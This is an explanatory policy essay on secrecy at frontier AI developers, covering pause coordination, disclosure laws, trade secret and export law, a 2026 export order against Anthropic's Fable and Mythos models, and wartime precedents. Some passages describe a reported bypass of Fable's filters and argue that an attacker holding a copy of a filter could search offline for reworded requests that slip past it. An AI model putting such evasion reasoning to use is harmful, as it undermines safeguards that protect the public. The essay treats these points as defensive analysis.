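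Companies sometimes pause without such a clause. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September without knowing whether others followed comparable standards. In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Its policy has stated since April that it may pause outside the listed scenarios. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster. Zero is therefore probably too low a payoff for a short pause taken alone, though it may be realistic for a long one.

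### Measuring progress without revealing methods

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed common safety standards, partly so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal built on a 22 November essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for shared measures of progress.

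OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) × Σ log p]

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between four equally likely tokens. A company can publish this number without describing how it trained the model.

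Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 4. A second model that gives the whole passage the same probability but splits it into 1,300 tokens has a perplexity of 2.9, so it looks much better even though both predict the passage equally well. Dividing the passage's total log-probability by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, provided that everyone used the same secret text.

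InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki acknowledges that comparison is difficult and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but they came from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. In the thought experiment, B would be unwise to pause based on a number that A calculated for itself.

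### Staying secure when the design is known

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains its full design, as long as the key remains secret. Many people have to know the design and replacing it takes a long time, whereas an army can change a key overnight.

Much of a safety framework works even when a thief knows about it. Two-person approval still requires two people, and a hardware cap that makes stealing the weights take a year does so whether or not its value is public. However, the level that triggers an alarm has to stay secret.

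The principle doesn't apply to a defence that works only if attackers don't know about it. In October 2024 Anthropic outlined 17 kinds of security control, and the outline is still on the page where it logs changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026). It kept the descriptions general to avoid helping attackers. One control was to plant fake model weights as a trap. Announcing the trap may help the defender, since a thief then has to doubt every file, but revealing which files are fake would make the trap useless.

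AI filters are another exception, because they have no equivalent of a strong key. Someone trying to guess a 128-bit cipher key faces about 3 × 10^38 possibilities. If a filter misses one in 10,000 reworded versions of a dangerous request, an attacker with a copy of the filter could find one that works after about 10,000 attempts on their own computer, where the developer can't see them. Without the copy, the attacker has to make every attempt through an account that the developer can monitor and close.

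A developer can keep filter settings, trap locations and test questions secret, as it would cryptographic keys, and replace them regularly. It should give outside testers enough detail to attack the filter, so that they can find its weaknesses before criminals do.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leave developers little room to keep a whole framework secret. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act.

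| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The framework, including how the developer sets and assesses thresholds, and a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and of each model's risk report, where they help to assess or reduce serious risks |
| Security | Describe and follow practices that protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering | Much the same | Set a goal that names the attackers to withstand, including insiders and outsiders without state backing, and take measures to meet it |
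| Redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws | Similar grounds | Anything that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| Private reports | Serious incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours | The full framework and risk reports, and serious security breaches within five days |

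The American laws require candour about security more than security itself. A company with weak protection could comply with SB 53's security provisions by describing its protection accurately and doing what it described. SB 53 also requires developers to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so a state could copy a frontier model and use it quietly for years without the developer having to report the theft under that law. The European code is better here because it treats the theft of weights as a serious breach in its own right.

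Trade secrets are the broadest ground for redaction, and the developer initially decides what counts as one. California requires the developer to describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as it safely can, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. An official could therefore check later whether a redaction protected a training method or hid an embarrassing score.

European officials see more than the public does. A signatory has to give the EU's AI Office an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached, which comes close to disclosing its release plan. The estimate helps the regulator prepare, but spies could try to get it from the AI Office as well as from the company.

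A reader may need two documents to understand one company's policy. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets Californian and European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic, too, covers legal requirements in separate documents.

### Redacted reports and evaluators inside the company

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It may remove material to obey the law, protect intellectual property or privacy, or keep dangerous information from the public. Since a July revision to its safety policy, it has had to acknowledge each redaction and try to give a brief reason. The revision also requires Anthropic to give the full report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic explained that some information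 was important to its risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely. Two hundred readers are still enough to make it hard for managers to hide a serious problem from everyone who would recognise it.

Outside reviewers can judge whether the redactions are fair. They receive almost everything, publish their disagreements, and must keep details such as a model's architecture, cost and size confidential. But this review is required only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is highly capable and the redactions prevent readers from assessing the risk themselves. The incentive that GovAI identified could therefore delay the review as well as the safeguards. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic alongside its board, has been able to request a review since April 2026, and it should do so before the company declares a model highly capable.

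A confidential filing lets a government see results that would be risky to publish, but rival developers can't use it to decide whether to pause. A regulator could help them by publishing one line for each developer, stating whether it has reached a threshold and whether it has paused. The test questions and training methods would stay confidential.

Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September to admit embedded evaluators, who could see more than any filing contains. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), they would check on site how well a company follows its safety rules. American bank regulators have long placed examiners inside the largest banks on similar terms. METR's review of Anthropic was a limited version of the idea, and it showed the public how fast the company was moving without revealing how it trained its models.

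But METR was there by invitation, and a company can stop inviting evaluators. In his November essay, Amodei called for a law requiring embedded evaluators, along with government or third-party testing and the power to block dangerous models. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and Anthropic has started with 14 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. An evaluator would need little more than two dates to check that a developer had waited.

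An evaluator that told rivals A and B only that they were level could restart the race that A had paused by mistake. If it instead told each that the other had reached its published threshold and stopped, both would have a reason to stay stopped.

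## Peacetime law: trade secrets, espionage and export controls

In peacetime, an AI company defends its secrets in court mainly with contracts and trade secret law. It can sue a former engineer or a rival, but can't search a house, arrest a spy or stop a researcher from boarding a plane. The US government can do some of these things, mostly under laws that predate large AI models.

### What counts as a trade secret

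An American company that wants to sue usually relies on the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It has to show three things about the information it lost:

1. It is business, scientific, technical or similar information, connected with a product or service that crosses state or national borders.
2. The owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. It has economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means.

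The company must also show that the defendant took, used or disclosed the secret improperly. Improper means include theft, bribery, deception, espionage and breaking a promise of confidentiality. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful, so a developer has no claim against a rival that finds the same training method by itself.

A court can order the defendant to stop using the secret, compensate the owner for its losses, and hand over any gains from the theft. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. In extraordinary cases, it can have officers seize the copies before the defendant hears of the lawsuit, which could matter a great deal if the weights are on a stolen disk.

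Most disputes about the second element are about how much protection is reasonable. In 1969 two photographers flew over a half-built DuPont chemical plant in Texas and took pictures that could reveal a secret process. A federal appeals court, applying Texas law, held that DuPont didn't have to put a roof over a building site to keep its trade secret rights. By that standard, a developer at RAND's SL2 could probably show that its protection was reasonable, even though a crime syndicate could still steal its weights. Anthropic's open file store in March 2026 is a harder case, because a rival who found the Mythos draft there could have argued that it had only read a public web page.

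The table applies the test to four kinds of secret.

| Secret | Measures a court would look for | Value from secrecy | Weak point in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Encryption, limited access, records of every copy | Easy to show from the cost of training | A court can't make them secret again after publication |
| Training recipe | Compartments, confidentiality agreements, exit interviews | The research time it saves, including on failed ideas | A rival may say it found the method itself |
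| Launch date | A list of who knows, agreements with partners | Real, but only until the announcement | The secret expires before the trial |
| Safety threshold | Restricted access to tests and filter settings | Clear for costly tests, doubtful for a bare number | Anything in a published framework is no longer secret |

If somebody posted a frontier model's weights online, the developer could still sue the thief, but it would struggle to stop others from downloading them once they had spread widely. The film industry faced a similar problem after a program for unlocking DVDs spread across the internet. In 2004, a California appeals court ruled that the industry's licensing body couldn't get a preliminary injunction against a man who had reposted the program, because too many people already had it.

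The third element, economic value, is the obstacle to treating safety thresholds as trade secrets. A test set that took a year to build has economic value because it would save a competitor money, but a bad score may only embarrass the developer. Companies that redact safety reports on trade secret grounds should have to meet this requirement for each passage they redact.

Trade secret law is hard to apply to distillation because the developer sells the model's answers to anyone who pays. A useful precedent is a 2020 appeals decision about Compulife, whose website gave free life insurance quotes. A competitor used a program to collect millions of them, and the court held that taking so many could be improper even though any visitor could look up a single quote. A developer could make a similar argument against a copier who used thousands of false accounts, but would first have to persuade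 a court that the answers together reveal something secret.

### Stealing for a rival and stealing for a state

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes trade secret theft a federal crime. It creates two offences, which differ mainly in whom the thief intends to help.

| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| What prosecutors must prove about intent | The thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and meant or knew that it would injure the owner | The thief meant or knew that it would benefit a foreign government or its agent |
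| Longest prison term per offence | 10 years | 15 years |
| Largest fine for a person | Usually $250,000 | $5 million |
| Largest fine for an organisation | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the value, whichever is greater |

The value includes the research costs the thief avoided. A company convicted of stealing a model that cost $200 million to develop could therefore be fined $600 million.

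A foreign state's involvement is hard to prove. In Linwei Ding's case, the judge threw out the economic espionage counts but kept the trade secret theft counts. An engineer who founds a company in China may hope for official support without having promised anything to an official. Prosecutors can charge both offences, so they can still convict someone of theft if they fail to prove the link to a state.

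Bringing the people behind a theft to trial is harder still. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none has been tried. The department did prosecute Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to obtain jet engine secrets from GE Aviation. Belgium arrested him in 2018 and extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. President Biden granted him clemency in November 2024 as part of a prisoner exchange.

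A company has a better chance in court against a foreign competitor that sells openly. Motorola sued the Chinese radio maker Hytera after engineers from Motorola's Malaysian office took thousands of files to Hytera, their new employer. A jury awarded Motorola $765 million in 2020. The courts later reduced the sum, but an appeals court confirmed that the trade secrets act could cover Hytera's foreign sales because Hytera had marketed the radios in the United States. A lawsuit like this would be useless against a state agency that only uses a stolen model internally.

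### Employees who leave and employees who warn

Confidentiality agreements define what staff must keep secret and for how long, and they help the employer prove that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. They are much easier to enforce against someone who copied files than against someone who remembers which experiments failed.

A non-compete clause avoids that problem by barring the person from working for a rival for a time. A federal court can't use the trade secrets act to avoid California's rule against such clauses. Under the act, a judge may not stop people from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse, "not merely on the information the person knows".

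In 1995 a US federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of his new job at Quaker for about five months, because he knew PepsiCo's pricing and marketing plans for the year and could hardly have avoided using them. An AI product manager who knows the next launch date is in a similar position, but California's courts have rejected that reasoning. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year. Many algorithmic insights would be out of date by then, so the non-competes probably protect the company's secrets, but they also keep researchers out of the field whether or not they would have revealed anything.

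Contracts can silence people who should speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. After the news site Vox revealed this, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had warned OpenAI's board about the company's poor protection against foreign theft. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking, because he had shared a document on future safety measures with three outside researchers. He said he had removed anything sensitive from it, and that the company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI denied that his security warnings led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't settle who was right, but the case shows how easily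 a company can find that a critic has breached confidentiality.

The trade secrets act gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in an employee's confidentiality agreement, or they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees from that employee. The immunity doesn't cover disclosure to a newspaper, and it doesn't clearly cover an employee who thinks a model is dangerous but can't name a law the company has broken.

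California's SB 53 fills part of the gap by protecting employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. The second ground helps with weight security because a large developer must follow the security practices it publishes. A covered employee who knows that the developer isn't following its published two-person rule can therefore report a violation. An engineer on another team who discovers the same thing may not have the same protection.

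### Warnings, clearances and secret patents

A warning is the easiest help for a government to give. The FBI can tell a company that hackers have entered its network, and the September advisory on distillation described the signs the whole industry should watch for. Better warnings often depend on classified intelligence, so the company needs people with security clearances to receive them, and those people may not be able to share the details with the engineers who have to fix the problem.

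An American company can't request security clearances just to vet its own staff. A government agency has to sponsor a clearance for work that involves government secrets, and foreign citizens generally don't qualify.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an application secret if publication would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. Violating one can bring two years in prison. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years. Such orders can do little for frontier AI, because a patent application has to explain how the invention works, so a developer that wants to keep a method secret doesn't file one.

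### The weights rule that nobody enforced

Export law covers files and technical knowledge as well as goods. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited chip exports and introduced a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", dual-use meaning that they have both civilian and military uses.

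The control applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The run in the training plan example, 100,000 chips for 90 days, would have used about three times that many. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of such models abroad, with exceptions for American firms and close allies. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open one, since foreign buyers could already download a stronger model. A cloud provider could also be liable for helping a customer break the rule. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised providers to ask whether customers intended to export a model they had trained.

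Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The administration argued the rule had stifled American innovation.

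The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the bureau removed it on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the removal included the entry for model weights. The bureau noted that the text had "never been enforced", so nobody knows whether a licence requirement would have made weights safer.

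The new rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know the data centre will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant policy shift, because the bureau had advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside export law.

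A Chinese company would need chips to run stolen weights, but the rule's threshold is too high to hinder it much. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each. The imaginary trillion-parameter model would fit in the memory of 16 H100s. The rule may still make it harder for a Chinese company to train a frontier model abroad.

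### The order against Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict a particular frontier model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known case of its kind. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with strong filters against hacking and gave Mythos, which has fewer filters, only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners.

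| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, and Anthropic turns both models off for everyone |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sues the government |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts certain trusted partners from the Mythos requirement, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's |
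| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable worldwide |

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company privately that a particular transaction now needs a licence, with immediate effect. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. This letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in a 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

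The letter went far beyond those countries to cover anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had to cut off all customers from the new models to be sure of complying. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. Its older models stayed available, but businesses had to find every tool that automatically called the new ones. Greenberg Traurig warned that a foreign employee's use of such a tool might count as an export even inside the United States.

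The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's filters. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make Fable work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed some software flaws and produced one demonstration of an attack. The company gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the demonstration.

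Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, the order cut foreigners off from help they could still get from a Chinese model. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's testers considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped a larger number of harmless programming requests. Lutnick then wrote that a licence was no longer needed. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that he listed Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to new models, so more officials will know its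 release plans in advance.

Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI agreed but objected to making this the normal process. The government got a similar result without a formal order, which suggests that a request can be very effective after a company has seen the government issue such an order.

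### Is using a model an export?

Weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as an export because someone can send a copy abroad. An ordinary user receives only answers, so the government needed a broader theory of what counts as an export to stop foreigners from using Fable.

If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California, export law can treat this as shipping it to that person's home country. This is called a "deemed export", and it applies only if the company releases the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares an AI service to finished software, which runs on a computer but doesn't show the programmer's instructions. The deemed-export rule excludes such software, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the instructions from it.

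The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. That reply is weakened by the fact that finished software can also be laboriously copied, and that possibility doesn't amount to a release. Rozenshtein raises another theory, that a particular answer might itself be controlled technology, for example if it contained what someone needed to build a regulated hacking tool. That theory would justify blocking dangerous answers much better than blocking a recipe or a translation.

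Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export law. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the government already had that power. Legion made some of these arguments in its lawsuit but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on the arguments, so the department could try the same method again.

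### Do the controls hurt the wrong people?

Loveless (2026) makes the best argument for the June order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, which is that officials should stop a possible export first and examine the technical facts afterwards. This makes sense for a transfer of weights because it can't be reversed, so a government that suspects one should be able to block it within hours. Access to a service is different because the developer can block one technique or close one account without cutting off other users.

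Nationality was also a poor test of danger. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that users can disguise their location and that an American can forward an answer to anyone. A nationality check would have excluded law-abiding users such as a hospital in an allied country, but a spy could have evaded it. Allied defenders also waited longer for Mythos, because the exemption of 26 June went to American organisations and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners when the controls ended.

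A control on weights alone would most affect the developer's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warns that it could bar some of the people needed to fix the problem and make foreign talent harder to recruit. Licences for individual employees would reduce the harm, but only if officials decided on them quickly.

The objection that export controls come too late is correct for a model that a foreign state has already stolen, because thieves don't apply for export licences. The law can still deter companies from hosting or selling the copy, and prosecutors can pursue anyone within reach, but the state keeps the weights.

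A licence is more useful before a theft, when a developer wants to place weights in a foreign data centre. The government can then require a security level suited to the likely attackers and refuse sites that fall short. Such a narrow control, with quick approval for allied sites that meet the standard, would do more for security than another worldwide ban on foreign users. It would also have to exempt models no more capable than those anyone can already download, as the 2025 rule did.

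### A voluntary accord and limits on travel

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for them. AP reported that Trump presented the accord as a way for the companies to police themselves. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

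An auditor could still improve weight security if allowed to test the defences rather than only read the company's description of them. For example, the auditor could check whether two people really approve each copy of the weights. A pledge to have controls doesn't commit a company to any particular security level, so developers at SL2 and SL4 could both keep it.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain an executive and use him in negotiations. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe the trip afterwards. The newspaper's sources described guidance rather than a general ban. DeepSeek is reportedly stricter and holds its employees'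 passports.

Unlike export licences, limits on researchers' travel make chance conversations at conferences and approaches by foreign recruiters less likely. But the researchers also miss what they would have learned at conferences, and they can still talk to foreigners online.

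## Wartime secrecy and the case for applying it to AI

During the Second World War, the US government censored researchers' letters and forbade them to visit other laboratories to protect the atomic bomb project. It can't do either in peacetime, though it can prosecute thieves and require export licences. Some people who expect AI to become a decisive weapon want developers to work under rules similar to the wartime ones, and they cite the bomb project as evidence that strict secrecy works. The history partly supports them, but the measures that worked best would be hard to repeat.

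### Physicists stop publishing

Physicists tried to keep the bomb secret before any government did. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis, had been considering a chain reaction since 1933, in which each atom that breaks up releases particles that break up others. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists thought the chain reaction wouldn't work and that scientific secrecy was wrong.

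German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. By mid-March 1939, Szilard and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in New York and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had found that each split released neutrons, the particles a chain reaction needs. Szilard's circle then cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists promised their support. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority.

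Joliot refused, and his group's refusal was enough to end the plan. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, he might also lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken American press report had made it look as if a group in Washington had already announced his main result. On 22 April his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

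The war made it easier for physicists to agree on secrecy. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so physicists could use graphite, a form of carbon, to build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but gave way when a senior colleague asked too. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting the element later called plutonium, which Weart calls the easiest route to a bomb. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process Turner had described, because they hadn't seen its connection with fission.

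Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors proposing that a committee review every paper on fission before publication. Authors would get credit for the original date once the danger had passed. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed on the subject, without government involvement. When Berkeley researchers discovered plutonium that December, they sent their results to a journal, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to a review in Inference (2021) of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, *Restricted Data*.

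### The army's compartments, vetting and censorship

The US Army took over the bomb programme, known as the Manhattan Project, in 1942. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, divided it into strict compartments. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, officials cut up factory blueprints so that nobody could work out a plant's purpose from one piece, and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. They also gave workers at one uranium plant a plausible but false account of what they were making. A June 1943 agreement listed what the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories could tell each other, and excluded the project's timetable.

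Szilard, who had campaigned for secrecy towards outsiders, hated these internal barriers. He told Congress after the war that they had delayed the bomb by 18 months because scientists could not put two and two together when "the two two's were in a different compartment". Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after a month, partly because of the policy. Groves claimed that compartments made people more efficient by keeping them to their own work. Neither claim can be tested, and each man had an interest in defending his view. But Groves made an exception at Los Alamos, where Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted on weekly meetings at which senior scientists could talk freely, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

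The Manhattan Project also relaxed its vetting to move faster. In 1943, Army investigators suspected that Oppenheimer still had ties to the Communist Party and offered replacing him as one option. Groves ordered his clearance anyway because he considered Oppenheimer essential. He later explained that finishing the bomb came before everything else, including decisions about whom to clear. Strict vetting would probably have excluded many of the project's best scientists, who were recent refugees, some from enemy countries.

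The Manhattan Project's staff checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for revealing stories. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or several other elements. Compliance was voluntary, and Groves had worried that the request would do more harm than good, because thousands of journalists would learn from it what the government wanted to hide. Local newspapers near the big plants could still print some news about them, because total silence about a huge building site would have looked suspicious.

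Despite the secrecy, investigators handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached people who shouldn't have had it, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most of these leaks seem to have been accidental. In one case, Protestant ministers in the South were preaching about the energy in uranium 235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. According to the army's history, people kept quiet largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front.

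### Fuchs and Hall

The project's leaders expected German spies but found none. According to the US Department of Energy's history, the successful spies worked for the Soviet Union, an ally that could appeal to some Americans' political sympathies.

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee, came to the project with a British team and reached Los Alamos in 1944. He worked on implosion, a way of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives, and gave the Soviets a detailed description of it in 1945. Theodore Hall, a Harvard physicist, joined the laboratory at 18 and approached the Soviets himself in the autumn of 1944 because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb. Neither man knew about the other, so Moscow could check their reports against each other.

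Compartments did little to stop them, because both needed to understand the bomb to do their jobs. Los Alamos also allowed more open discussion than the rest of the project. Tighter compartments there might have limited what they learned, but would also have slowed the scientists solving the hardest problems.

The army didn't know its secrecy had failed when it wrote in a 1944 internal history that investigators had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information" (Aftergood, 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). American codebreakers only identified Fuchs in 1949, from old Soviet telegrams. Britain arrested him early in 1950. Hall never faced trial, partly because a prosecution would have exposed the codebreaking. An AI developer that has found no theft could also have missed one.

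The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, using a design close to the American one. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The country still had to find uranium and build reactors, which took most of the four years after Hiroshima.

### The Smyth report and the law of 1946

Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth's long account of the project. The report told the public how the bomb had come about and also helped Groves keep other things secret. Thousands of scientists were about to go home and talk, and the report gave them a clear limit by allowing them to discuss only what was in it. It covered the general physics, which other countries could work out, but left out most of the engineering and the method of implosion.

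Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania used Smyth's report, an official account of the project, as a starting point for seminars and worked out more than it disclosed. They compiled their notes into a book in early 1946, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. A censor who objects to a particular passage in such a book suggests that the passage is correct. Deletions can be just as revealing. The first version of Smyth's report mentioned that waste products could choke a reactor, but a later edition left this out, and Soviet readers reportedly noticed the omission when they compared the two.

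The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 made much of wartime secrecy permanent. It created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power, until a new civilian commission released it. The law allowed the death penalty for passing on such data with intent to injure the United States. Lawyers describe restricted data as "born secret" because the law covered it even if it came from outside a government laboratory, so a private citizen could break the law by publishing her own idea.

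A similar law for AI would be far stricter than today's rules on trade secrets or exports. It could cover a student's new training method from the moment she thought of it, even if she had never seen a developer's files.

### Hiding the date of the Normandy landings

The Allies couldn't hide that they planned to invade France in 1944, because the preparations filled southern England with troops and ships. They concentrated instead on hiding the date and the landing site. In April Britain closed much of its coast to visitors and stopped most foreign embassies from sending coded messages home. An American general who said at a dinner party that the invasion would come before 15 June lost his rank and had to leave the country.

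The Allies also gave the Germans a false plan. They invented an army group in south-east England, with dummy landing craft and fake radio traffic, to make an attack near Calais seem likely. Juan Pujol, a double agent whom the British called Garbo, sent the Germans reports from a network of agents who didn't exist. Three days after the landings he reported that Normandy was a diversion, and German commanders kept strong forces near Calais for weeks.

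The deception stayed useful after the date of the landings had passed. General Eisenhower resisted lifting the embassy ban straight afterwards, because that would have suggested the main attack had already come. The Allies could also read many German messages, so they knew whether the enemy believed the story. An AI developer hiding a launch date has no comparable lawful way to check what a rival believes.

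### Commercial secrecy and wartime security

The table compares the usual practice of companies with that of the United States and Britain in the 1940s.

| | Commercial secrecy | Wartime security |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep a lead in research and sales | Deny an enemy a weapon, or time to prepare |
| Legal authority | Contracts and trade secret law | War powers, military orders and espionage law |
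| Who has to comply | Staff, contractors and partners who signed an agreement | Soldiers and project staff, sometimes whole towns; American newspapers complied voluntarily |
| Penalties | Dismissal and damages; prison for theft | Prison, and in some cases death |
| Duration | Weeks for a launch date, years for a method | Officially until the operation or war ends; decades for atomic secrets |
| Accepted cost | Less than the expected loss from a leak | Large losses of time, money and freedom, if they help to win |
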